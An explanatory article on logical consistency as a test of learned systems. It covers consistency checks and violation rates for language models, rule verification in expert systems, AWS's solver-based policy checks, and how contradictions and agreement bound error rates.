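# Logical consistency as a check on learned systems: when enforcing it improves reliability and when it only appears to

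## What logical consistency is and how it is measured

In machine learning, a system is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true together. Consistency differs from correctness, which means that an answer matches the facts or the intended label. A tester needs an answer key to measure correctness but can find a contradiction without one. Researchers therefore use consistency to test systems whose answers nobody can yet grade, and as a training target where labelled examples are scarce. Both uses depend on how well consistency indicates correctness.

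Language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, sometimes contradict themselves. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, which answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so someone who had never heard of an albatross could still tell that one of these answers is wrong, but not which one. Newer models have the same weakness. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on prompts and their negated versions, presented separately, and the models often gave the same answer to both.

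The albatross example is slightly ambiguous in English. A listener can take "Is an albatross not an organism?" as an invitation to agree, so "yes" can be a fair reply to both questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) raises this problem about questions of the form "Is it not probable that...?" and instead uses pairs such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?". Plain statements also avoid the problem. In an example from *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), a model judged both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero" to be true.

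### The form of a check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave a general definition. They had in mind systems such as chess engines, whose single decisions people are not strong enough to grade. Take a group of inputs x₁, ..., xₙ and the system's answers y₁, ..., yₙ. A consistency check pairs a relation R between the inputs with a relation S between the outputs, chosen so that whenever R holds of the inputs, S holds of the true answers. The system passes if S also holds of the answers it actually gave. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who propose to train language models for this property directly, write the check as a score:

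φ(x₁, ..., xₙ, y₁, ..., yₙ) = 1[R(x₁, ..., xₙ) → S(y₁, ..., yₙ)] − 1

The term 1[...] equals 1 when "R implies S" holds and 0 when it does not, so the score is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for a contradiction. In the albatross case, R is "the second question negates the first" and S is "the two answers are opposite". R holds but S fails, so the score is −1. If two questions are unrelated, R is false, so the implication holds automatically and any pair of answers scores 0.

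If the true answers satisfy S whenever R holds, then a violation of S proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. If S is too strict, correct answers can fail the check. Pres and colleagues' rule for factual consistency, read literally, is too strict in this way because it requires opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. The rule works in their own example, where the model has just learned to accept one of the two statements, but not for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia", which contradict each other and are both false. A safe rule for such a pair requires only that the model not accept both.

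Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation they find is a real mistake, and accept that they will miss some mistakes. One violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it never breaks a rule is hard for most properties. Software engineers have long used the same idea in metamorphic testing, where they run a program several times and check a relation between the outputs without knowing what any one output should be.

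### The main kinds of rule

In the simplest case, paraphrase, two questions that mean the same thing must get the same answer. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) pairs "Is it true that cats are mammals?" with "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" The rule also applies outside language. Fluri and colleagues mirrored chess positions, swapping White's and Black's set-ups, and compared an engine's evaluations of the two boards.

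Negating a question must reverse its answer, and negating it again must restore the original answer. For example, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" asks whether cats are mammals, so the answer is still yes. Scoring must allow an exception when the premises leave a question open. "Cannot be determined" is then the right answer to both the statement and its negation, and Gu and Chen label such questions that way.

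Implication rules out only one combination of answers. All iron is metal, so a model that calls a material iron must not deny that it is metal. The contrapositive of "if P then Q" is "if not Q then not P", so a material that is not metal is not iron. The two forms are equivalent because each excludes only the case where P is true and Q is false. Neither supports the converse, "if Q then P", since copper is a metal but not iron. Gu and Chen also use the contrapositive to rewrite premises. Their base question gives the rule "If it is raining, then the ground is wet", adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The rewritten version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the answer must still be yes.

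Transitivity means that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?", yes to "Does a bird have feet?" and no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Any two of these answers are compatible, so a tester must compare all three to find the contradiction.

If a system answers with probabilities, the basic rule is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that breaks this rule by giving 0.5 to Trump's election as US president and 0.7 to the election of someone else, for a total of 1.2. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Fluri and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with the 2026 football World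 Cup, where a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Violations vary in size, and small ones may be noise. A forecaster that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next has not made a serious mistake. Paleka and colleagues therefore use measures that grow with the size of the inconsistency, and they set the threshold for failure at a violation equivalent to giving two rival parties chances of winning that add up to 110%.

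### The violation rate

The violation rate is the share of groups of related questions for which a model's answers break a rule. If a model gives contradictory answers to 30 of 200 pairs of questions, the rate is 15%.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, point out that the violation rate can be misleadingly low because "if P then Q" counts as satisfied whenever the model denies P. A model that denied that anything was iron, for example, would never break the rule about iron and metal. To account for this vacuous satisfaction, they also report a conditional violation rate, which counts only those groups in which the model's own answers make the "if" part true.

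The two rates can differ widely. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on a standard dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradiction is symmetric, so if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Given 100,000 sentence pairs in both orders, the model broke this rule on 18.6% of all pairs. Among the pairs it labelled a contradiction in at least one order, it broke the rule on 60.3%. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the rule applied to only about three pairs in ten, and the model satisfied it vacuously on the rest. The conditional rate doesn't measure how often the rule applies, and Li and colleagues want both rates to be low. Cheng and colleagues note that the consistency score reported for several later systems is one minus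 the conditional rate.

A violation rate also depends on which groups of statements the tester picks. Checking transitivity across n statements means checking on the order of n³ triples, or about a billion for a thousand statements, so testers check a sample instead. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions likely to reveal contradictions, rather than picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many contradictions in the same engine. Two violation rates are therefore comparable only if their groups were sampled in the same way.

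### Three properties that share the name

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Much of the confusion comes from three properties that researchers measure in different ways.

One form of consistency is stability over repeated samples. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures stability as the probability of the model's most frequent answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the word choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely next word, so stability is almost perfect whether or not its answers are correct. Even with random sampling, a model can be highly stable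 and wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in substance, in every further sample (fifteen in its experiments).

Stability over wordings is a different measurement, because the tester rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) collects the answers to n wordings of a question and averages their similarity over all pairs. Suppose four of five wordings produce "yes" and one produces "no", and similarity is 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise. Then 6 of the 10 pairs agree, and the score is 0.6. If the same five answers came from repeated samples of one prompt, the share of the most frequent answer would be 0.8. The literature uses "consistency" for both measures.

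Logical compatibility between different questions, the property defined at the start, is the most demanding of the three. Stability over samples is the weakest because it concerns a single prompt, and stability over wordings adds only the paraphrase rule. A model that answered "yes" to everything would have both kinds of stability but would contradict itself whenever it was asked about a statement and its negation. Logical compatibility includes the two weaker properties only if the rule set (the logical statements that the answers must satisfy) contains the paraphrase rule and the tester applies it to every sampled answer. Still, the negation rule alone guarantees a little stability over wordings. If "P" and "not P" receive opposite answers, and so do "not P" and "not not P", then "P" and "not not P" must receive the same answer.

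Gu and Chen use "family consistency" to mean the share of question families in which every answer is correct. A question family is a base question plus logically related versions whose correct answers follow from the base answer. Measuring this requires an answer key, so "joint accuracy" is a clearer name for it.

### Consistency and correctness

A single answer can be right or wrong, and the family of answers it belongs to can be consistent or contradictory. The table shows all four combinations for the answer to "An albatross is an organism", which should be "yes". The answer to the negated statement should be "no".

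| | The two answers are consistent | The two answers contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer is correct | "yes", and "no" to the negation | "yes", and "yes" to the negation |
| The first answer is wrong | "no", and "yes" to the negation | "no", and "no" to the negation |

The lower left cell is a consistent error. The model is wrong about albatrosses, but the error fits its other answer, so checking this pair for consistency will not reveal it. In the upper right cell, the first answer is correct but the two answers contradict each other, so anyone who removes the contradiction has to decide which answer to change and may change the correct one.

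One of the four combinations is impossible for the family as a whole, because answers that are all correct are always consistent if the rules are true. A rule is true if S holds of the true answers whenever R holds of the questions. If every answer given is the true answer, then S also holds of the given answers whenever R holds of the questions, and the score is 0. The rules must be true because under the false rule "if it is a bird, it can fly", correct answers about penguins would count as a contradiction.

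Consistent answers can still be wrong. The three questions about sparrows allow eight patterns of yes and no, and the transitivity rule excludes only "yes, yes, no." Of the seven that remain, one is entirely correct and six contain at least one wrong answer. One of those six is "no" to all three questions, which satisfies the rule because the rule constrains the third answer only when the first two are "yes." *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) notes that its method improves consistency under explicit logical constraints but does not guarantee that the underlying judgments are correct.

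Li and colleagues connect the two notions by treating a labelled example as a rule with no "if" part, such as "the answer to this question is yes". An ordinary mistake then counts as a violation, and when labels are the only rules, the violation rate is the error rate.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

A contradiction shows that an answer is false, but not necessarily that the model has failed at its task. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that this depends on the training. A model trained only to predict text is supposed to match that text, and text from the internet contradicts itself. If the model gives both a claim and its negation a probability above one half, it may be doing its task well. The paper calls such a model arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make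 truth part of the standard for the model's internal states, and then the norm of consistency applies, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. For degrees of belief, the paper relies on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which says that for any set of probabilities that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is closer to the truth however things turn out. In the Trump example, 0.4 and 0.6 have a smaller total squared error than 0.5 and 0.7 whether he wins (0.72 against 0.74) or loses (0.32 against 0.34). The weak point is the claim that such training aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters may reward only what they themselves believe, and they leave open what the link to truth requires. They also note that when a model is first trained on inconsistent text and then tuned for truthfulness, its contradictions may come from a failure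 of rationality or from faithful imitation of the text. To separate the two, they propose experiments on models trained from scratch on text whose coherence the experimenter controls.

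## Why a consistent set of rules can still give wrong answers

Engineers who build systems on explicit rules check the rules for contradictions, which can reveal mistakes in them. Rules that pass this check can still produce wrong answers. Whether the answers are right depends on the five properties below, and the check establishes only satisfiability, meaning that all the rules can be true at once.

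| Property | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Can the rules all be true at once? | The rules alone |
| Truth | Are the rules true of the world? | Evidence about the world |
| Coverage | Do the rules decide the cases that arise? | Knowledge of which cases arise |
| Faithful translation | Do the formulas mean what the original text and facts meant? | Comparison with the original |
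| Entailment | Does the output follow from the rules and facts? | The rules, the facts and the output |

A solver is a program that searches for a way to make all the formulas in a set true together and reports if there is none. It can settle satisfiability and entailment because both depend only on the formulas. To test whether an output is entailed, the solver adds the output's negation to the rules and facts. If they cannot all be true together, the output follows. Truth, coverage and translation depend on things outside the formulas, so the solver cannot settle them.

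### The penguin example

The statements "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "Tweety is a penguin" are consistent, because they could all be true in a world where penguins fly. They entail that Tweety flies, which is false. The deduction is valid, and the error comes from the premise that all birds fly.

Adding the true statement "penguins do not fly" makes the set inconsistent, because it then entails both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not. Deleting any one of the four statements restores consistency, but deleting the new one brings back the wrong answer. Only one deletion removes the falsehood, and nothing in the formulas identifies which. Solvers that repair a language model's contradictory beliefs face the same difficulty.

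Deleting "all birds fly" is the right fix and leaves only true statements, but they no longer determine whether a sparrow flies. The rule "all birds except penguins fly" covers sparrows and causes no contradiction, but it is wrong about ostriches. A set of rules can also leave a question open because a fact seemed too obvious to write down. Cheng and colleagues give the example "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge. Harry read *Walden*." A human reader concludes that Harry gained knowledge, but a solver returns "uncertain" because the formulas omit that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

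A contradiction can also stay hidden until a particular case arises. The general statements "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" are consistent, but they can all be true only if no penguins exist. A consistency check on these rules would pass, and the contradiction would appear only when someone added the fact that a particular animal is a penguin.

In classical logic, which most solvers use, a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose a rule set entails both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly". If Tweety flies, then "Tweety flies or the Moon is made of cheese" is true, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But Tweety does not fly, so the other part must be true, and the Moon is made of cheese. The same steps prove that the Moon is not made of cheese. To test whether the rules entail an output, a solver adds the output's negation to the rules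 and checks whether they can all be true together. If they cannot, the output passes. Contradictory rules can never all be true, whatever is added to them, so every output passes.

A rule set needs to be consistent, because an inconsistent one supports every answer and its opposite. But the first three statements about Tweety show that consistency is not enough to make the answers right. The same is true in mathematics. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, is consistent, then it stays consistent after adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new theory then proves that false statement.

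In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner on such a logic and had a language model judge separately whether it could verify a statement and whether it could refute it. In a medication-safety knowledge base with 228 asserted and 712 inferred statements, the reasoner found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as the inference that opioids are not addictive. The knowledge base still counted as satisfiable in that logic, so the individual contradictions were far more informative than the overall verdict.

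### Checking the rules of expert systems

Developers of expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules collected from specialists, were already dealing with these problems in the early 1980s. One such system, ONCOCIN, advised Stanford physicians on cancer patients receiving experimental treatments. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules. They argued that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee a fully debugged rule set, and that developers can use a checker before the system can run.

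The checker collected all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of the drug Cytoxan within one chemotherapy regimen. It then listed every combination of the conditions in those rules. In the published example there were three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. With two values each, they gave eight combinations. The checker looked for four kinds of problem:

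- conflict, where two rules apply in the same situation and give different results
- redundancy, where two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result
- subsumption, where two rules give the same result but one has extra conditions, so that the other always applies when it does
- missing rules, where no rule applies in a situation that needs a result.

Two Cytoxan rules conflicted for patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose in a later cycle that was also the first after radiation. One rule reduced the dose because of the blood counts and the other did not. Two of the eight combinations of conditions had no rule. The program could print a missing rule in English, but it left the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

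Only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundancy is harmless if the system stops at the first rule that applies, but a system that adds up evidence would count the same evidence twice. An apparently missing rule may concern a combination that makes no medical sense. Suwa and colleagues therefore had the program display possible errors and let experts judge them. The program found missing rules that the oncologist had overlooked, and conflicts that usually arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues did not measure whether the advice became more accurate.

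None of these checks compared the doses with medical knowledge. If every Cytoxan rule had contained 2,500 milligrams instead of 250, the program would have reported the same conflict and gaps, because the error would have been consistent across the rules.

ONCOCIN's designers also handled exceptions by marking some rules as defaults, which applied only if all ordinary rules failed. The checker therefore did not flag a default dose and a special dose as a conflict. Similarly, if "birds fly" were a default and "penguins do not fly" an ordinary rule, the system would give the right answer about Tweety without a contradiction.

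Later tools added more checks. One of them, CHECK, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, also looked for circular chains of rules in expert systems built with Lockheed's software. Specialists came to call this kind of work verification, as distinct from validation. *Expert System Verification and Validation* quotes the definition "verification means building the system right". Validation is usually defined as building the right system. In practice, it meant running test cases and judging the system's advice, which requires a standard of good advice that has to come from outside the rules.

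### Checking a chatbot against a written policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, most of them at AWS, explain how it works. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. For each chatbot answer, language models then extract premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer claims). A solver compares these with the rules and returns one of four main verdicts:

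- "impossible" if the premises contradict the rules
- "invalid" if the rules and premises exclude the conclusion
- "valid" if the rules and premises entail the conclusion
- "satisfiable" if the rules and premises allow the conclusion but do not entail it.

The system gives "impossible" precedence over the other three. Without that precedence, premises that contradict the rules would make every conclusion valid.

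The paper's example is a park with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that visitors can buy for less than face value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Two Claude models accepted this answer, which looks right because the ordinary senior price comes to $35.75. The solver found that paying with credits is cheaper. A visitor who uses credits gets a smaller discount, but $15 of credit costs only $9, so the total falls to $35.34. The solver therefore returned "satisfiable", meaning that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy.

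A "valid" verdict proves only that the conclusion follows from the formal rules and premises. The answer can still be wrong if the rules don't match the policy, the premises don't match the conversation, or what the customer said is false.

AWS's accuracy claims need careful reading. In its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and it repeats the 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The main figure in the paper is 99.4% "soundness", which An and colleagues define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, and the checker wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 answers it should have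 approved, and its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%.

A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, satisfying the measure vacuously by declining to answer. An and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure, so they also report the share of correct answers approved. The table compares the product with a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) that judged the same answers without a solver.

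| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Language-model judge, three votes that must agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| Language-model judge, one vote with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

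Most of the product's advantage in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. If the three-vote judge had approved only 179 answers, as the product did, its usual error rate would have meant about 14 wrong approvals, compared with the product's 10.

An and colleagues reply that a refusal does little harm, because the chatbot can revise its answer using the solver's feedback or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. The checker itself judged validity, so the rise does not show that the revised answers were correct. Stronger evidence for caution comes from 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source text. After up to ten rounds of revision, the checker had approved an answer to only one of them, while three of the four rival methods had approved answers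 to all 14.

AWS made all of these measurements itself. The main test used a dataset that AWS has not released. The team generated the wrong answers in it mechanically, for example by removing conditions or negating claims, and concedes that real chatbot errors may differ. The test also used rule sets that no person had corrected, so customers who correct theirs carefully might get better results.

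### Where translation errors enter

An and colleagues also translated Ryanair's refund policy, and the penguin problem reappeared. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both the general rule and this exception into rules without exceptions. The checker then returned "impossible" for a correct test answer, that a passenger denied boarding was due a refund. The two rules are consistent with each other, but together they imply that being denied boarding never causes anyone to miss a flight that operated.

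People then spent several hours correcting the rules. On 62 test cases, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. Only about a third of the cases were held out during the corrections, so the gain on new cases may be smaller. Some questions had no answer in the policy's text. For example, passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay, but the policy does not make clear whether a passenger who still took the flight qualifies.

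A single bad rule can cause a similar problem. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* describes a translation that includes "eligible for parental leave" as a fact with no conditions. The check then returns "impossible" for every statement that an employee is not eligible, even though the rule set is consistent. The chatbot's answers are also translated, and according to the same guide, the success of that step depends mainly on the written descriptions of the variables. When a test fails, the fault may be in the rules or in the translation of the test, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*.

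Solvers cannot detect a mistranslation that leaves their verdict unchanged. For instance, if a translator turns "greater than" into "less than", both versions may be satisfiable. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Case Western Reserve University and AWS, studied such cases. Its benchmark has 950 machine translations of 197 problems, and 260 of the translations produced the right verdict but were not logically equivalent to the reference translation. The rate in ordinary use may differ, and some of the 260 may be acceptable alternative readings.

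Singh and colleagues compared ways of telling the faithful translations from the others. They measured the probability that each method scores a faithful translation higher than an unfaithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The solver's verdict scores exactly 0.5 because it is the same for both. Agreement among five samples scored 0.863, so it is some evidence of faithfulness. A language model they trained on solver-checked examples scored 0.961 when given only the problem and the translation, and 0.955 on the 652 translations whose source text was not in its training data.

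AWS's product relies on agreement between three translations, which gives no warning if all three contain the same mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a Stanford paper with no AWS authors, measured how far a related form of agreement can be trusted. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then used a solver to check whether the two logical versions were equivalent. At first, 45% to 66% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the body of law. After the models tried to repair the failures, 78% to 86% passed.

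To see whether equivalence indicated a faithful translation, the team used a smaller language model to compare the original English with the back-translated English. Across all the repair methods they tried, the model judged that the meaning had drifted in 16.2% of the rules that passed the solver's check and 28.1% of those that failed. Passing is therefore fairly weak evidence of a faithful translation. If the first translation drops a condition, the back-translated English lacks it too, and the second translation matches the first, so the rule still passes. The drift figures are uncertain because the smaller model is unreliable on legal text.

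Agreement is neither sufficient nor, strictly, necessary for a faithful translation, although Amrollahi and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient." A good first translation can fail the check because of a mistake in translating it back. When Claude diagnosed its own failures, it traced more than half of them to the final step.

How much a translation error matters can depend on who uses the rule. *Safe Autoformalization*, by Acar and Goldweber of AWS (2026), starts from the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate this into a formula that accepts any valid credential, or into one that requires a particular security protocol and a signed token. A company that enforces the rule needs a formula at least as strict as the intended meaning, or violations will get through. For a customer who relies on the rule, the formula must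 be no stricter than that meaning, because otherwise the customer will assume protections that do not exist.

In their method, a solver ranks the candidate formulas by strictness, and a language model then judges the difference between each formula and the next. The method made a safe choice in all 20 cases that experts assessed, while choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of them. When the same language model judged each formula as a whole, it made an unsafe choice in 25% of the cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. In a larger test of the new method on 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that an automatic judge had flagged.

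Often the original text has no single correct translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for translating English specifications into a logic for sequences of events, removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Where a text is ambiguous, its owner has to decide what it should mean and then check that the formal rules match.

People find that check hard without help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool for analyzing cloud access policies, the rules that determine who may use which resources. The tool computes which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. In the paper's user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

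## What contradictions and agreement reveal about the error rate

Suppose a model answers yes or no to 100 statements and to the negation of each. In 20 of these pairs, it gives the same answer to the statement and its negation, so exactly one of the two answers is wrong. In each of the other 80 pairs, either both answers are right or both are wrong. The model has therefore made at least 20 errors in its 200 answers, and as many as 180 if all 80 consistent pairs are wrong.

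In general, if a share v of the pairs is contradictory, the error rate lies between v/2 and 1 − v/2, which here means between 10% and 90%. Contradictions therefore guarantee a minimum error rate, but a model with no contradictions could still have any error rate from 0% to 100%. The range is narrowest when every pair is contradictory, because exactly half the answers are then wrong.

These figures assume that the rule is true, that each statement is either true or false, and that the model must answer yes or no. For other rules, a violation shows only that at least one answer is wrong. For example, a model might call a material iron but deny that it is metal. If the material is iron or wood, exactly one answer is wrong, but if it is copper, both are.

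One error can also cause several violations. A model that wrongly calls the whale a fish, but correctly says that it is a mammal and produces milk, breaks two rules with one mistake. A tester can get a valid lower bound on the number of errors by counting only violated groups that share no answers.

### What repair does to accuracy

A procedure that enforces the negation rule must change one answer in each contradictory pair. If it changes the incorrect answer, both answers end up correct, and if it changes the correct one, both end up incorrect. If the procedure chooses at random, about 10 of the 20 pairs end up entirely correct and 10 entirely incorrect. Consistency rises from 80% to 100%, but the expected number of errors in those pairs is still 20. A tester could use the negation check to find the pairs with errors before the repair, but not afterwards.

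Now suppose the procedure picks out the wrong answer with probability c. Each contradictory pair gains a correct answer with probability c and loses one with probability 1 − c, for an average gain of 2c − 1. Each pair contains two answers, so accuracy over all the answers changes by

v(2c − 1)/2

With v = 0.2 and c = 0.7, about 14 pairs gain a correct answer and 6 lose one. The net gain is 8 correct answers out of 200, or 4 percentage points. With c = 0.3, accuracy falls by 4 points. Even a perfect procedure gains only 10 points, because it leaves the consistent pairs unchanged.

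Enforcing consistency therefore improves accuracy only if something picks out the right answer more often than chance. The consistency rule can't do this because it treats both answers alike. The information needed to choose might come from the model's confidence, its answers to other questions or a known fact. Probabilities are a partial exception, because for any inconsistent forecast there is a consistent one that is always closer to the truth.

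A simple way to make the model perfectly consistent is to keep its answer to each plain statement and give the opposite answer to the negation. If the model makes most of its mistakes on negations, c is above one half and overall accuracy rises, but someone who asks only about the plain statements gets the same answers as before.

Repair raises joint accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are correct, by vc. In this example, random repair adds 10 points without changing the expected number of wrong answers, because it concentrates the errors in fewer pairs.

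Contradictions can be useful even to someone who cannot tell which answer is wrong. Withdrawing both answers in a contradictory pair removes one right answer and one wrong one. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs are consistent, and both answers are right in 70 of those. Withdrawing the contradictory pairs then raises accuracy from 80% to 87.5% on the remaining answers, but leaves 40 questions unanswered.

### Agreement between sources with independent errors

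The consistent pairs leave the error rate open because both of their answers may be wrong. An assumption about how often two answers are wrong together can close this gap. Take two sources that answer the same yes-or-no questions, with error rates e₁ and e₂. Their errors are independent if knowing that one source is wrong makes it neither more nor less likely that the other is. The sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

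a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

which rearranges to

(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a − 1

This is one equation with two unknowns. A third source gives three agreement rates, one for each pair of sources, and three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve source 1 and dividing by the remaining one gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If all three sources have an error rate of 0.1, each pair agrees on 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 of the questions. Then 2a − 1 is 0.64, so the right-hand side is also 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which gives the original error rate, (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The method needs no answer key, and it also works when the sources have different error rates. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

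The formula requires the sources to be better than chance. Three sources that are wrong 90% of the time agree as often as three that are right 90% of the time, so the square root could be 0.8 or −0.8.

The same reasoning applies to a statement and its negation, because the answer to one implies an answer to the other. With 20 contradictions in 100 pairs, the error rate could be anywhere between 10% and 90%. It would be about 11% if the errors in the two answers were independent and equally common. But a model that has a fact wrong is likely to get both questions wrong, so the true rate could be much higher.

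Shared errors make the estimate too low. Three copies of one model always agree, so a = 1 and the formula gives an error rate of zero, whatever the true rate. Partly shared errors lower the estimate less. Suppose three sources all answer the same 80% of the questions correctly and guess independently on the rest. Each is wrong 10% of the time, but each pair agrees on 90% of the questions, so the formula gives an error rate of only 5.3%. The estimate is too low because the errors all fall on the same hard questions, even though the guesses are independent.

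*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula that does not assume the sources err independently. For two sources giving yes-or-no answers, the first source's accuracy minus the rate at which the two agree equals the second source's error rate minus twice the share of questions both get wrong. Agreement therefore equals the first source's accuracy when that source shares exactly half of the second's errors. In the paper's example, two classifiers each get two of four cases wrong and have one error in common. They agree on half the cases, and each is right on half. The formula is exact, but counting the shared errors requires labels.

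Several research groups have built estimators on this idea. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that their estimates approach the true accuracies as the data grow if the classifiers are independent. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, relax some of the usual assumptions and look for the error rates that best fit the observed agreement. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real datasets.

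In a later paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical rules, such as that an object can belong to only one of several categories. Their method assumes that classifiers that agree are more likely to be right, and that a broken rule means at least one classifier is wrong. The second assumption always holds if the rule is true, but the first depends on how the classifiers' errors are related. The estimates were again within a few percent of the truth, this time on four datasets. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the researchers had labels to check the estimates against. Someone without labels cannot confirm that the errors in a new dataset are related in a way that lets the method work as well.

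### Learning from agreement

Independent errors can also help train a model. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) considers examples with two separate descriptions, or "views". For instance, a web page can be described by the words on the page and by the words other pages use to link to it. In co-training, a separate classifier learns from each view, and each classifier labels new examples for the other.

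Their main theorem assumes that either view is enough to determine the label and that the views are independent given the label. Among home pages of university courses, for example, the words on a page must carry no information about the words in the links to it. Suppose a classifier that uses the links is only slightly better than chance. Because of the independence, its mistakes look like random noise to a classifier that uses the page's words. If the second classifier can learn despite random noise, it can reach any desired accuracy without further labelled examples. If the views were identical, the mistakes would follow a pattern in the words, and the second classifier could learn them.

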